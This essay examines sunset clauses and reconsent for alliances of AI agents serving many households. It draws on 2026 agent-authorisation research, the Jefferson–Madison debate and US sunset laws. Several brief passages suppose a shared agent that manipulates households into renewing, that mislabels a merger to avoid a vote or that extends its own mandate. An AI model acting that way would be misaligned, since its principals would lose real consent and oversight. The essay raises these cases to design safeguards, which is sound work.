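# Sunset clauses and periodic reconsent for alliances of AI agents

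## What would it mean for an alliance of AI agents to expire?

A sunset clause ends an arrangement on a set date unless someone renews it. Legislatures write such clauses into laws, and states write fixed terms into treaties. The same device could apply to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks such as shopping, booking or negotiating for a person. If agents that serve different people pool their powers, those people may want the pooling to end automatically unless they consent again.

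A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts, and a delegate is an AI agent that acts for one principal. An alliance is a group of delegates that pool resources, information or decisions under shared terms. A merged agent is a single system formed from several delegates. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a protocol for agents with different owners, calls a working session "multi-principal" when at least two independent principals each have an agent in it and nobody has authority over everyone else's agents. To settle a dispute in such a session, the principals therefore need an agreement, a policy they fixed beforehand or an arbiter they all accept.

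Delegating a task raises the principal-agent problem, in which the delegate may have other motives, withhold information and act against the intent behind the task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) say that most current AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda. They expect this to change in markets where agents act for many users, organisations and other agents with unknown objectives.

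The most obvious reason for delegates to combine is bargaining power. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a user and an agent provider who bargain jointly with a digital platform. How much the pair can get depends on what they would still have if talks failed, which is little when the platform can shut the agent out at will. The model has one user, but the same logic applies to groups, because a supplier loses far more when thousands of households walk away than when one does. The quality of the agent also matters. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes Project Deal, a marketplace in which Claude agents traded the real belongings of Anthropic employees with no human in the inner loop. The more capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones, so a household with a weak agent would have reason to join a group that can pay for a strong one.

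Shared information can also prevent collisions. Qian and colleagues had three agents review one software change, first in turn with people mediating, then in parallel under MPAC. The time agents spent waiting for each other or redoing work fell from about 69 seconds to 3. This was a single run against a slow baseline, so it is weak evidence of the gain to expect elsewhere.

In this work, agents for separate people have so far combined on a small scale. The live demonstrations of MPAC mostly involve two or three agents. In one, agents for a father, a mother and a child plan a five-day trip. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) studies one agent that serves many users, each an independent principal. It tests whether the agent follows explicit rules about whose wishes count and who may see what, and leaves the general weighing of conflicting preferences to future work. Groups of agents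 that serve one person can already be much larger. *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, mentions a model, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task.

An end date has to end something in particular, but AI systems can copy, split and merge, so it may be unclear how many agents there are. This is the main problem Arbel and colleagues address in their work on legal liability. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. Its actions have legal effect only when an AI presents its digital certificate. An expiry date written into that certificate would apply however many copies of the AI used it. *Coalitional agency*, an essay that is speculative by its own account, describes a single agent as a coalition of bargaining parts, much as the United States formed from separate states. A merged agent might preserve its members'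 separate claims, but nothing guarantees this.

### Ten thousand households

Suppose ten thousand households in one region each have a delegate that buys electricity, broadband, insurance and groceries. The delegates form an alliance in which they share the prices they find, forecast demand together and let one common agent negotiate and sign supply contracts for everybody. An electricity supplier grants a discount as long as at least 7,000 homes take part. The founding terms have to settle what happens after two years, and there are at least five ways to do it.

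| Arrangement | What the terms provide | If every household stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Permission revocable at will | No end date; a household may withdraw on any day | The alliance continues |
| Automatic renewal with a right to leave | A new two-year term begins for each household that has not given notice | The alliance continues |
| Scheduled review without lapse | The households receive a report after two years and may vote to change or end the alliance | The alliance continues |
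| Sunset clause with reconsent | The alliance ends after two years unless enough households vote to renew it | The alliance ends |
| Non-renewable term | The alliance ends after two years whatever the households vote | The alliance ends |

Tacit consent is agreement that someone infers from the absence of objection. Revocable permission, automatic renewal and scheduled review all rely on it, and they differ mainly in when a household can leave and whether anything prompts it to reconsider. Reconsent is a principal's fresh, express agreement to continue, and only the sunset clause makes the alliance's survival depend on it. A right to leave may be no substitute, if only because leaving takes effort and ending the whole alliance takes the effort of many households at once. Under a non-renewable term, the alliance ends even if every household supports it, and households that want another one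 have to draw up terms and recruit members again.

An arrangement lapses when nobody renews it in time. In an alliance, this can happen to individual memberships or to the alliance as a whole. Suppose that 6,400 households vote to renew, 600 refuse and 3,000 never answer. Under individual lapse, the 3,600 that did not renew drop out and the rest continue. Under collective lapse, if renewal requires two thirds of all members, it needs 6,667 votes, so the alliance ends for everyone, including the 6,400 who wanted it. A simple majority threshold would keep the alliance going, but the terms would then also have to say whether the 3,600 stay in. Individual lapses can also destroy what the remaining members renewed for without triggering any collective rule, because an alliance of only 6,400 homes loses the electricity discount.

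Silence is ambiguous, since some of the 3,000 may have wanted to stay and missed the message. Ending an alliance that its principals want is a mistaken lapse, and continuing one that they would reject on informed reflection is a mistaken renewal. The common agent could also push the households towards yes through what it tells them or what options it leaves them. Renewal is manufactured when it comes from the alliance's own influence rather than the principals' independent judgement.

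If the households decline to renew the alliance, they face the fallback, the state of affairs after it lapses. In the mildest version, each delegate goes back to buying alone at list prices, keeps its own records, and sees its current contracts through to their end. In a harsher version, the delegates have merged, the purchase histories are held by the merged agent, and a household that lets the arrangement lapse starts again with nothing. The same sunset clause can lead to either fallback, but the prospect of starting again with nothing is close to a threat, and leaves households without a real option to refuse. The fallback is therefore as much a part of the clause as the expiry date.

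### Time limits on a single agent's authority

The idea of a sunset clause for a whole alliance comes from laws and treaties, but computer scientists published many designs in 2026 in which individual agents' permissions expire. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats a delegation as a contract with conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds", that the system checks every time the agent asks to do something. If the agent passes part of its task to another agent, the permitted scope may only shrink. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agentic AI, recommends that every permission specify the resource, the allowed operation, the limits on that operation, the expiry and whether the agent may pass the permission on.

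A permission can also end with an event. *Lingering Authority* (2026) follows a coding agent that has to copy a new setting from one file to another. The agent gets access to the second file when it needs it and loses that access when that piece of work is done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a "heartbeat" design in which an agent's authority expires within a fixed time once the parent that created it goes silent. This is close to a sunset clause, since silence ends the authority. But a heartbeat shows only that the parent is still running, and a household's software can run for years after the household has stopped caring about the alliance.

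*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a long-term mandate, a two-level design called AgentBound. The owner signs a "standing delegation" that fixes the agent's identity, the widest scope it may have, how often it runs and a hard expiry date. The agent cannot act on this document directly. At the start of each cycle, the system fetches the owner's latest rules and uses the delegation to issue a short-lived permission for one task. A household might sign for two years of grocery shopping, and its agent would then get a fresh permission every week. If the household bans a shop, the ban applies from the next cycle without a new signature. Kaul and colleagues have specified a benchmark for the system but have not yet reported results.

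For one owner this is a sensible design, and its expiry date works much like a sunset clause with reconsent. The automatic update is more awkward in an alliance. If a majority of the 10,000 households changed the common rules, the same mechanism could apply the change to every household's standing delegation, including those of households that had voted against it. Their signatures would still be valid, but for terms they had not seen when they signed.

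### Unexpired but stale

An expiry date limits how long authority can last, but it does not show that the authority is still valid before then. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem authorisation decay. While the token is still in date, the task may be complete, the user may have changed the instructions, or the data may have become more sensitive. The paper notes that a call which is valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. Checking more often is the obvious remedy, but it leads to fatigue and blanket approvals.

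The agent can change as well as the task. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) examines whether an old grant still holds after someone replaces the model, the software around it, its memory or the network of agents it delegates to. In its terms, the household could set a fixed limit on the agent's authority that no record of good performance can raise, while changes within that limit determine whether the current grant survives. A household's delegate that joined in January on one model may run on another by June, and by then the common agent may have taken in a second alliance from the next region. The January permission would still have eighteen months left, even though the arrangement had changed considerably.

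*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) handles part of this with version numbers. Each pair of principal and agent has an "epoch", a counter that advances whenever the agent's effective authority changes, and a checkpoint rejects any request that carries an old number. A separate number tracks the basis for granting that authority, because an approval can lose its support while the agent's formal powers stay the same.

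Agents can also exceed a limit together while each stays within its own permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one, which together buy two. The paper's solution is a shared record in which a purchasing agent reserves part of the allowance, in one indivisible step, before it buys. A household that caps its spending at 200 euros a month would need the same protection if its own delegate and the alliance's common agent could both spend against the cap.

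### When one principal withdraws

Revocation raises a harder problem, because in an alliance many people authorise the same agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent delegations as a graph in which arrows run from those who grant authority to those who receive it. Suppose that agents A and B both delegate to a shared agent C. If A withdraws, C still has authority through B. The agents that should lose authority when someone removes an arrow $e$ from the graph $G$ are exactly those that every path of authority reached through $e$:

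$$T(e,G)=\mathrm{reach}(G)\setminus \mathrm{reach}(G\setminus\{e\})$$

Here $\mathrm{reach}(G)$ is the set of agents connected to a trusted starting point by an unbroken path. A simpler method that cancels everything downstream of A's arrow would shut C down although B still wants it. Another that searches only A's own organisation may miss an agent elsewhere whose authority came only through A. In the workflows that Liu and colleagues replayed, 13 of 25 combinations of workflow and input contained an agent that, like C, had more than one parent.

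They also show that withdrawals can have a different effect together than they have separately. If only A or only B leaves, C keeps its authority, but if both leave, C should stop. A system that works out each departure separately and then combines the results would leave C running. This matters for any alliance with a common renewal date, since thousands of permissions could expire at the same moment.

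Knowing who has lost authority does not stop work already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a remote worker with two independent authorisations. Before the first one ends, the worker's queue accepts a job under it. The controller then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the local process exit, but the queued job can still go through. Shutting the worker down would destroy legitimate work under the other authorisation, while leaving it alone would let it keep acting under the cancelled one.

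Their protocol retires the old authority in a central record, then has every service provider put up a "fence" that refuses later actions under it. The worker may continue only after the system explicitly moves it to the remaining authorisation. In their tests, late actions got through when the system relied on cancellation alone or updated the central record without the fences. When it used both the record update and the fences, it rejected them. If a provider cannot supply evidence, the protocol returns "indeterminate" and never treats a timeout as proof that everything has stopped.

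When a household leaves the alliance, the common agent can go on serving the neighbours but must stop using that household's budget, data and weight in negotiations. Zhou and Zhang point out that revocation cannot recall information a recipient already has, so the supplier keeps the consumption figures it has seen. After two years of membership, the household's fallback is therefore somewhat worse than its position before joining.

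### Many principals, one term

These rules govern the authority of particular agents for particular work. An alliance also needs a rule for how many principals must still agree for the common arrangement to continue. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, distinguishes "all-of" authority, which requires current permission from every relevant principal, from "any-of" authority, which requires it from only one. All-of is the default, which suits a purchase that needs both a manager's approval and money from the finance department. In an alliance of 10,000 households, an all-of rule would let any one household stop the joint contract by refusing. Under an any-of rule, the alliance could continue with a single supporter after the other 9,999 had left.

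Most sunset clauses for an alliance would fall between any-of and all-of authority. Let $R$ be the number of households whose consent is current and $q$ the number the terms require. The alliance continues only if $R \geq q$. Any-of authority is the case $q = 1$, and all-of authority is the case where $q$ equals the full membership. With $q = 6{,}667$, the alliance continues until 6,667 households remain, and the next departure ends it for everyone. The rule in VERA would keep the shared agent running down to the last household. Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude threshold approval and say that it needs a different target function.

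Other designs have about the same limits. Kaul and colleagues leave governance by several parties to future work, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists reconciling policies from several principals as a research need. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a withdrawal partway through a task may not reach every agent involved, and says that agents acting for several parties will need protocols for group consent. MPAC has the most features for separate principals. Its plans have time limits, an agent can leave and declare what should happen to its unfinished plans, and a coordinator can close the session. But none of its 21 message types lets the people behind the agents renew their consent to the session itself.

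## Must consent be renewed to remain valid?

If a household's signature remains valid until the household withdraws it, an alliance doesn't need a renewal vote. Anyone who wants one has to explain why consent that was valid when given should later expire. Political writers have argued about this since the eighteenth century in relation to constitutions and public debts. None of those discussed here was writing about AI agents, so this section extends their arguments to the ten thousand households by analogy.

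### Jefferson's nineteen years

The best-known argument that consent expires is in a letter of 6 September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*. Jefferson was the American minister to France, where a national assembly was about to draft a constitution. He argued that one generation has no right to bind another because the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, a premise he took to be self-evident. Usufruct is the legal right to use a property and enjoy what it yields without owning it or running it down.

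Jefferson argued that a man's claim to his land ends when he dies, and the land reverts to society. His children or creditors may receive it, but only because society has passed a law giving it to them. He therefore has no natural right to commit the land, or whoever holds it next, to paying his debts. If he had, he could spend several generations' income in his lifetime, and the land would belong to the dead. Jefferson then reasoned that a society has only the combined rights of its members, so a generation has no natural right to bind its successors to its debts either. A society can pass a law that makes an heir pay, but when one whole generation replaces another, nobody has authority over both to pass such a law, and Jefferson compared the two to independent nations.

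To work out how long a generation lasts, Jefferson first imagined one whose members are all born on the same day and all die 34 years after turning 21, which was the average remaining life of a 21-year-old in the mortality records. This generation could bind itself for 34 years at 21, for 33 years at 22, and for one year at 54. Because real generations overlap, he then measured a generation by the death of a majority of its members instead of all of them. Under this rule, an act of society stays valid until half of the adults alive when it passed have died.

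For the figures he turned to a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gives the ages at 23,994 deaths. He supposed a society in which that many people are born each year and die at the ages in the table. By Jefferson's count it always has 617,703 members, of whom 348,417 are over 21, and 10,675 more turn 21 every year. If $A(t)$ is the number of the original adults still living after $t$ years, the term $T$ is the point at which

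$$A(T)=\tfrac{1}{2}A(0)=\tfrac{1}{2}\times 348{,}417\approx 174{,}209$$

Jefferson read off 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19. This is much shorter than 34 years because the adults alive on any given day include old people as well as those who have just come of age.

Some versions of the letter give 34 years throughout, including the one in *The Correspondence of Thomas Jefferson*, a collection of extracts arranged by subject. The historian Marcus Cunliffe (1982) explains that Jefferson began with 34 years, then adjusted his arithmetic because births and deaths are continuous. Jefferson told his physician, Richard Gem, that he had overlooked this in his hurry.

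Jefferson imagined that the generation of Louis XV had borrowed from Genoa in order to eat, drink and be merry, on condition that France would pay nothing for 19 years and 12⅝ per cent a year for ever after. (This is roughly 5 per cent interest on the original loan after it has compounded at 5 per cent for 19 years.) He thought the next generation would owe Genoa nothing. He wanted France to declare that any new public debt still unpaid after 19 years would be void, which would make lenders more cautious and wars harder to finance. He applied the same limit to constitutions and laws, and wrote that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

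### Why he thought repeal was not enough

Jefferson argued that the power to repeal a law is not equivalent to an expiry date, so the living have not necessarily accepted the laws they leave alone. Anyone who offers repeal as an equivalent, he wrote, has already granted that the living have the right in question. Repeal would be equivalent only if the majority could get its way fairly and without impediment, which is true under no form of government. The people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, and every proposal meets various checks. Factions take over the public councils, bribery corrupts them, and private interests draw representatives away from the people they serve. A law can therefore remain in force after it has lost majority support. If the law has an expiry date, the people who want to keep it face these obstacles instead.

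The philosopher Michael Otsuka defends Jefferson's proposal in *Libertarianism Without Inequality* (2003). Agmon (2016) draws on Otsuka's reading in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?* and imagines a foreign country that declares its laws to apply in the United States but allows Americans to repeal them by majority vote. Americans would still deny that those laws had authority over them. Being able to repeal a law does not create a duty to obey it in the meantime. An alliance that enrolled every home in a region and let residents opt out would face the same objection from anyone who had never signed.

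Others held similar views, though they did not all want laws to lapse. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*, by the Constitutional Law Foundation, traces the idea to Thomas Paine's 1786 writing on the charter of an American bank. Paine put a generation at 30 years, held that no public act could stay in force for longer, and suggested writing the limit into the constitution. In France, Condorcet also wanted to limit constitutional laws to one generation. The declaration of rights in the French constitution of 1793 stated that one generation cannot subject future generations to its laws. The constitution let voters demand a revision but set no expiry date, and the revolutionary government suspended it before it took effect.

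Jefferson's later proposal was also milder. In an 1816 letter to Samuel Kercheval about Virginia's constitution, he asked for "revision at stated periods", again of about 19 years. This is closer to a scheduled review than to a sunset clause, because he asked for a chance to choose again and did not say that the old constitution would lapse if nobody took it. In a 1976 essay for the literary magazine VQR, Peterson thinks that Jefferson probably never meant anyone to apply the doctrine rigorously. The essay contrasts Jefferson with Rexford Tugwell, whose plan for a new American constitution would have made every constitution void after 25 years by its own terms.

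### Madison's reply

Madison answered the letter on 4 February 1790, a few days after receiving it, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. The United States Constitution, which he had done much to design, had been in effect for less than a year. He divided the acts of a society into three classes: the constitution, laws with commitments the legislature cannot revoke at will, and ordinary laws.

He thought a constitution revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, which even a rational government may need. Each revision might also create factions that would otherwise never have formed. And if society had to act to keep its government in existence past a fixed date, an accident or a delay could leave society without a government for a time.

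On commitments, Madison rejected Jefferson's premise, arguing that nature gave the living the earth only in its natural state. The dead improved it, and people who benefit from the improvements are obliged to carry out the wishes that came with them. He added that some debts also serve people who are not yet born, such as a debt incurred to repel a conquest, which would harm many generations. He thought the existing debt of the United States might be mainly for the benefit of posterity, and that 19 years might be too short to repay it. He proposed instead that the living should not owe more than they have received, though he admitted that few national debts would pass this test.

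His objections to the expiry of ordinary laws were practical. Most property rights depend on such laws and would lapse with them, and people who wanted to restore the old distribution would then fight those who wanted a new one. The mere possibility of a lapse would lower the value of property, increasingly so as the date approached. Uncertainty would also discourage steady work and give the shrewd and enterprising an advantage over everybody else.

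Madison then used Jefferson's point about repeal against him. He agreed that, because of the obstacles to passing laws, the power to repeal a law protects people less from oppression than the chance to reject it. But anyone trying to re-enact an expiring law would meet the same obstacles, so an expiry date is a poor protection against anarchy.

Madison saw no alternative to the received doctrine of tacit assent, and he suggested that Jefferson's own scheme depended on it. The scheme relies on majority votes, and a majority's right to bind a minority comes from an agreement made for convenience, not from nature. In strict theory, every member must first have accepted that agreement, but people born later never expressly did. If their silence cannot count as acceptance, society must either reenact every law unanimously whenever new members arrive or get each new member's express assent to majority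 rule.

This is the strongest part of the reply, because it applies even if all the predictions of disorder are wrong. Madison still allowed that the doctrine might fit a constitution in theory, and that his objections to the expiry of ordinary laws might be "merely practical". He thought the principle useful in some cases. He said it would give him "singular pleasure" to see it announced in the proceedings of the United States, as a curb on a generation that might impose unjust burdens on its successors, though he had little hope that this would happen.

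Cunliffe has no doubt that Madison won the debate. Conner (2025), in *Jefferson and Madison Letters*, adds that history has fulfilled Madison's wish for a lasting Constitution. But its survival is poor evidence of consent, since a constitution that is hard to amend would last even if many people stopped agreeing with it.

### When does staying count as agreeing?

David Hume criticized the idea of tacit consent in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He compared a poor man who stays in his country to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep. The man on the ship can leave only by jumping into the sea, so his staying aboard should not be taken as consent to the captain's authority. In a passage that Rubenfeld quotes in *The Moment and the Millennium* (1998), Hume also objected that a founding contract assumes that the fathers' consent binds their children, which republican writers would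 never allow.

Otsuka accepts the point about the ship and asks what would have to change for staying to be a real choice. Agmon summarises the answer as requiring that resources be equal enough for everyone to afford to move, that there be enough different political societies to choose from, and that a body above them settle their boundaries and disputes and keep the distribution fair. Bertram (2004), in *If the past is another country, how about a declaration of independence?*, suggests that such demanding conditions may lead readers to give up the idea that legitimacy rests on consent. In a comment there, the political theorist Jacob Levy argues that if tacit consent is not consent, no actual state can pass the test, so either the theory fails or no state is legitimate. Levy leans towards the view that the theory fails.

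Agmon uses Otsuka's conditions against Jefferson. If the conditions hold, people consent by staying, and a vote every 19 years is superfluous; if they fail, the vote is insufficient, because two groups still live under laws they never accepted. One is a "lost generation" that comes of age just after a vote and may wait up to 19 years for the next. By Jefferson's own figures, half of all living adults have never voted on the laws when the term ends, because the number of adults in his model is constant and half of the original ones have died. A vote every four years would shrink this group but cause more frequent political battles. Otsuka doubts that regular votes would cause much turmoil, because parliaments in Britain and Israel can already change basic laws by simple majority and seldom make drastic changes.

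The other group consists of people who do not accept the majority's right to decide for them. Agmon's example is Mohanad, a Palestinian who became an Israeli citizen after Jewish forces took his city in 1948. He votes because it may help elect someone who will promote his interests, which does not show that he consents to the state's authority. People who do not vote have shown even less sign of consent. Agmon argues that if legitimacy requires everyone's consent, a state with the consent of 50 of its 100 citizens is no more legitimate than a state with the consent of none. On a looser view, which counts how many people's rights a state infringes, the first state is better, and Jefferson's votes would also be an improvement. The looser view seems more sensible for an alliance, at least if those who refuse can leave. A group in which 9,000 of 10,000 households have recently consented has a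 stronger claim to legitimacy than one that has heard from nobody.

Other writers doubt that present agreement should have such priority. Rubenfeld reads Jefferson's letter as a declaration of independence from time itself, and connects it with a culture absorbed in the present moment. In his later book *Freedom and Time*, he argued that a people governs itself by making commitments and living up to them over the years. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how the consent of the governed can be compatible with a convention that pre-empts later consent. He answers that a crowd of individuals cannot decide anything together until it has settled on a procedure, so limits set by an earlier generation can give a later one the power to act. St. John, in a review of Holmes's book *Passions and Constraint*, describes the same view, that a democracy needs constitutional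 limits in order to function. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that choosing a procedure in advance is different from binding oneself.

Holmes's point applies to the households. An alliance cannot put everything up for renewal at once, because a renewal vote needs a list of members, a threshold and somebody to count the votes, and all of these must still be in place after the alliance's other powers end.

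### Households that signed for themselves

Jefferson's argument is about people who never agreed. In the alliance, these would be a daughter who turns 18, a partner who moves in, or an heir who takes over a house along with its contracts. The natural remedy is to ask each of them for consent at that point. Madison mentioned this possibility for new citizens and treated it as a difficulty, but an alliance can do it with one message. Nobody would then be bound without being asked, and there would be no reason to end the arrangement for everyone else.

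The founders are in a different position. Jefferson thought that people of 21 could bind themselves for the rest of their expected lives, and Rubenfeld quotes Locke as saying that a man is bound by his own promises but cannot bind his children. Neither gives a reason why a household that signed two years ago should have to sign again. Even if Jefferson's majority rule applied to membership, it would give a term longer than two years. If a tenth of the member households moved away each year and were replaced, half of the founders would still be there after about six and a half years. Turnover alone would justify a two-year term only if about 29 per cent left each year.

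For adults who joined, the case for reconsent has to rest on something else, such as a change in circumstances. A household that agreed to pool its grocery orders may find that the common agent now also chooses its insurer. If the original terms did not cover insurance, the agent needs new consent regardless of any renewal date. If a broad clause that few people read did cover it, the household has formally agreed to something it may never have pictured. The further the alliance moves from what people had in mind when they joined, the weaker their signatures are as evidence of what they want now.

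The agents may also have changed, and Jefferson's reasoning applies more closely to this case. He wrote that a generation could keep its constitution in force only until that generation "ceased to be itself". An alliance can lose all its original agents while keeping all its principals, and a household's trust in one common agent does not automatically extend to its successor.

Both reasons, though, favour asking when the change happens. If a merger takes place in March, a renewal vote the following January comes ten months late, and if nothing has changed by January, the vote repeats a question that people have already answered. A fixed date is useful mainly as a backstop. Many small updates may add up to a different agent even if none was large enough to trigger a vote. A fixed date also means that nobody has to judge which changes are large enough. If the common agent makes that judgment,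 it may have reasons to call a merger routine maintenance.

Madison's point about improvements limits this argument. Suppose that the alliance borrows 3 million euros for shared batteries, or 300 euros per household, and that the batteries save each household 60 euros a year. Leaving interest aside, the savings take five years to cover the loan. Jefferson's rule would forbid a two-year alliance from taking on the debt, or would leave the lender with the loss. Under Madison's, a household that joins in the third year can fairly take on part of the remaining debt, as long as its share is no more than the benefit it receives. Similarly, a household that leaves still owes for the savings it has already had. Consent to stay in the alliance can therefore expire while liability for past benefits continues. The alliance could write this into its terms from the start, and lenders could see the expiry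 date before agreeing to lend.

### Does an easy exit make expiry redundant?

If a household can leave on any day without losing anything, Agmon's argument suggests that a renewal vote adds nothing. Otsuka's conditions are also easier to satisfy in an alliance than in a state, because a household can change its buying agent without moving house, learning a language or finding a new job. If it can take its records, afford to buy alone and choose among several rival alliances, its decision to stay is reasonable evidence of consent. Periodic renewal would then mostly produce paperwork and some accidental lapses.

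But each member's power to leave an alliance is different from the members' collective power to end it. Suppose electricity cost every household 1,000 euros a year before the alliance existed. Members now pay 980, but they dislike sharing their data and would pay 60 euros to avoid it, so membership in effect costs them 1,040. Suppliers have raised the price for non-members to 1,100. Each household is therefore better off staying, and none leaves even though all are free to. Yet all of them would be better off if the alliance dissolved and the old price returned.

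Individual renewal would not help, because each household would compare 1,040 with 1,100 and sign again. A vote on whether the whole alliance should continue would help, because the households would choose between 1,040 and 1,000. They could hold that vote without a sunset clause if somebody called it, but they would face obstacles like those Jefferson listed. The households cannot easily assemble, since most of them know one another only through their delegates. The common agent may hold the only complete list of members. The delegates that ought to carry a proposal to dissolve the alliance belong to it themselves.

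Madison answered that people who cannot organise a repeal may not manage a renewal either. In the earlier vote, with 6,400 households in favour, 600 against and 3,000 silent, the alliance ended because renewal needed two thirds of all members. If ending it had needed two thirds instead, the alliance would have continued, because only 600 voted against it. The households' opinions are the same in both cases, but the result changes because silent households count against whichever side must reach two thirds.

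The obstacles are not quite equal, however. The people who run an alliance have the member list, the means of contact and usually a wish to carry on. They have little reason to help opponents find one another under a right of repeal, but a sunset clause requires them to reach the members themselves, so the work falls on those best able to do it. Madison's reply does not remove this advantage of expiry. But because the people running the alliance need the members' consent, they also have a motive to influence the answer.

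The weight Madison's fear of anarchy deserves depends on what the alliance does. If a state's property laws lapsed, nobody would know who owns what, but members of a lapsed buying group in the mild version described earlier would only go back to list prices and could form another group later. His objection is much stronger if a merged agent holds the households' records, manages their insurance and controls their heating, and a missed deadline would stop all of it at once. His remark about the shrewd would also apply, because households with capable delegates of their own could secure good contracts before the deadline while the rest waited.

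Expiry does the least harm in an alliance that people can easily leave, but such an alliance also needs it least. As members come to depend on the alliance, their staying becomes weaker evidence of what they want, and a lapse does them more harm. A founder who waits until reconsent is clearly necessary may therefore find that it has become dangerous. It is safer to write the clause while the households can still manage without the alliance, and to keep them able to do so.

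## Do sunset clauses end laws and powers in practice?

Jefferson and Madison argued about expiry dates from principle and from guesses about how people would behave. American legislatures have since set end dates for agencies, emergency powers, surveillance and tax breaks, and these cases show how often laws and powers that are due to end unless renewed actually end. The cases all concern governments, so they apply to alliances of AI agents only by analogy.

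### Agencies that have to justify themselves

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by the citizens' group Common Cause. The law would abolish state licensing boards on a set date unless the legislature renewed them after a review. Within about five years, 36 states had sunset laws. Richard Kearney, a scholar of public administration, surveyed the states in 1990 and found that about a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs. Reviews took up a lot of staff time, and the bodies they abolished were mostly minor boards.

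Texas has kept its 1977 sunset law. A Sunset Advisory Commission of ten legislators and two members of the public reviews each agency, usually every 12 years. Its staff publish a study with recommendations, anyone may testify, and the agency survives only if the legislature passes a bill to continue it. By the commission's own tallies, the legislature has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright and closed about 50 more, moving their work elsewhere. It has continued about four in five of the agencies reviewed, usually with changes to how they work. Nobody knows how many of the closed agencies would have closed without a deadline.

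The deadline has also caused trouble that had nothing to do with an agency's merits. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its session without passing a routine bill to renew several agencies, including the board that licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor wanted a special session on property taxes and on which bathrooms transgender people may use, and the stalled bill gave the governor a reason to call one. In 2019 the plumbing board's renewal failed because the two houses disagreed about moving its work to another agency. Hardly anyone wanted Texas to stop licensing plumbers, and the governor kept the board running by using disaster powers still in effect after a hurricane.

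### Emergencies that the president renews

The expiry rule in the National Emergencies Act seldom ends an emergency. Little recounts in an article for History that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including one Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933. Congress ended all four in the 1976 Act and tried to stop this from happening again. An emergency now ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice of continuation in the preceding 90 days and sends it to Congress, according to a presidential message reproduced by congress.wiki (2026).

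An emergency declaration gives the president access to powers in many other laws. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* points out that the Act does not itself describe these powers. Most declarations have involved a law that lets the president block property and restrict trade. The president, who holds these powers, also decides whether to keep them, and can do so by issuing a short notice.

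The Brennan Center's running list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, shows that 45 of the 89 emergencies declared between November 1979 and July 2025 were still in force on 24 June 2026, although the Preamble's title gives a total of 48. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest on 14 November 1979, during the hostage crisis in Iran. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extended it past its 47th anniversary. The notice's stated reasons are that relations with Iran have not returned to normal and that the two countries are still carrying out agreements dated January 1981.

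Emergencies end mostly because a president revokes them. The Brennan Center lists four that nobody appears to have terminated or continued, including the one for the 2009 swine flu pandemic. A fifth, over Russian uranium, expired in 2013, but a new declaration already protected the same property. One of the emergencies concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018, because the White House had issued the previous renewal notice early and sent the next one late. Presidents have kept renewing it as though it had not lapsed. In 2014 President Obama ended the substantive provisions of an emergency concerning Iraq but left the emergency in place, and it was still in place in 2026.

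Congress can also end an emergency, but since 1985 it has needed a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019, Congress twice voted to end an emergency at the southern border, and President Trump vetoed both resolutions. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* notes that until 2023 Congress had never tried to end an emergency that used the main sanctions law. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023.

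Some renewals may well be justified, since letting a sanctions emergency lapse could release property that the government has good reason to block. The rule also requires the president to publish a reason every year, so an emergency is less likely to be forgotten the way Roosevelt's was. But no one without a stake in the powers has to agree to the renewal. An alliance would have much the same arrangement if its common agent could extend its own mandate by sending the households a notice.

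### The surveillance power that lapsed

Intelligence agencies used the power in Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but Congress renewed it. The section let agencies collect the calls and emails of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) traces it to a temporary law of August 2007, which expired the following February. Congress enacted Section 702 in July 2008 with an automatic repeal date. It renewed the section in 2012, 2018, 2023 and 2024, each time with a new end date.

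Congress made most of its changes to the law during renewals. The 2018 renewal required the government to adopt rules for searching the collected data. The 2024 renewal banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target and required yearly training for FBI staff who search the data. It also broadened the power by adding drug trafficking to the subjects agencies may investigate and widening the range of businesses they can compel to help.

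It is harder to tell how much the deadlines changed what the agencies did. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the anoni.net community, reports that the FBI's count of its searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 act wrote into law approval procedures that the FBI already had. The coming deadline may have encouraged the FBI to tighten its procedures early, but the figures alone cannot show that.

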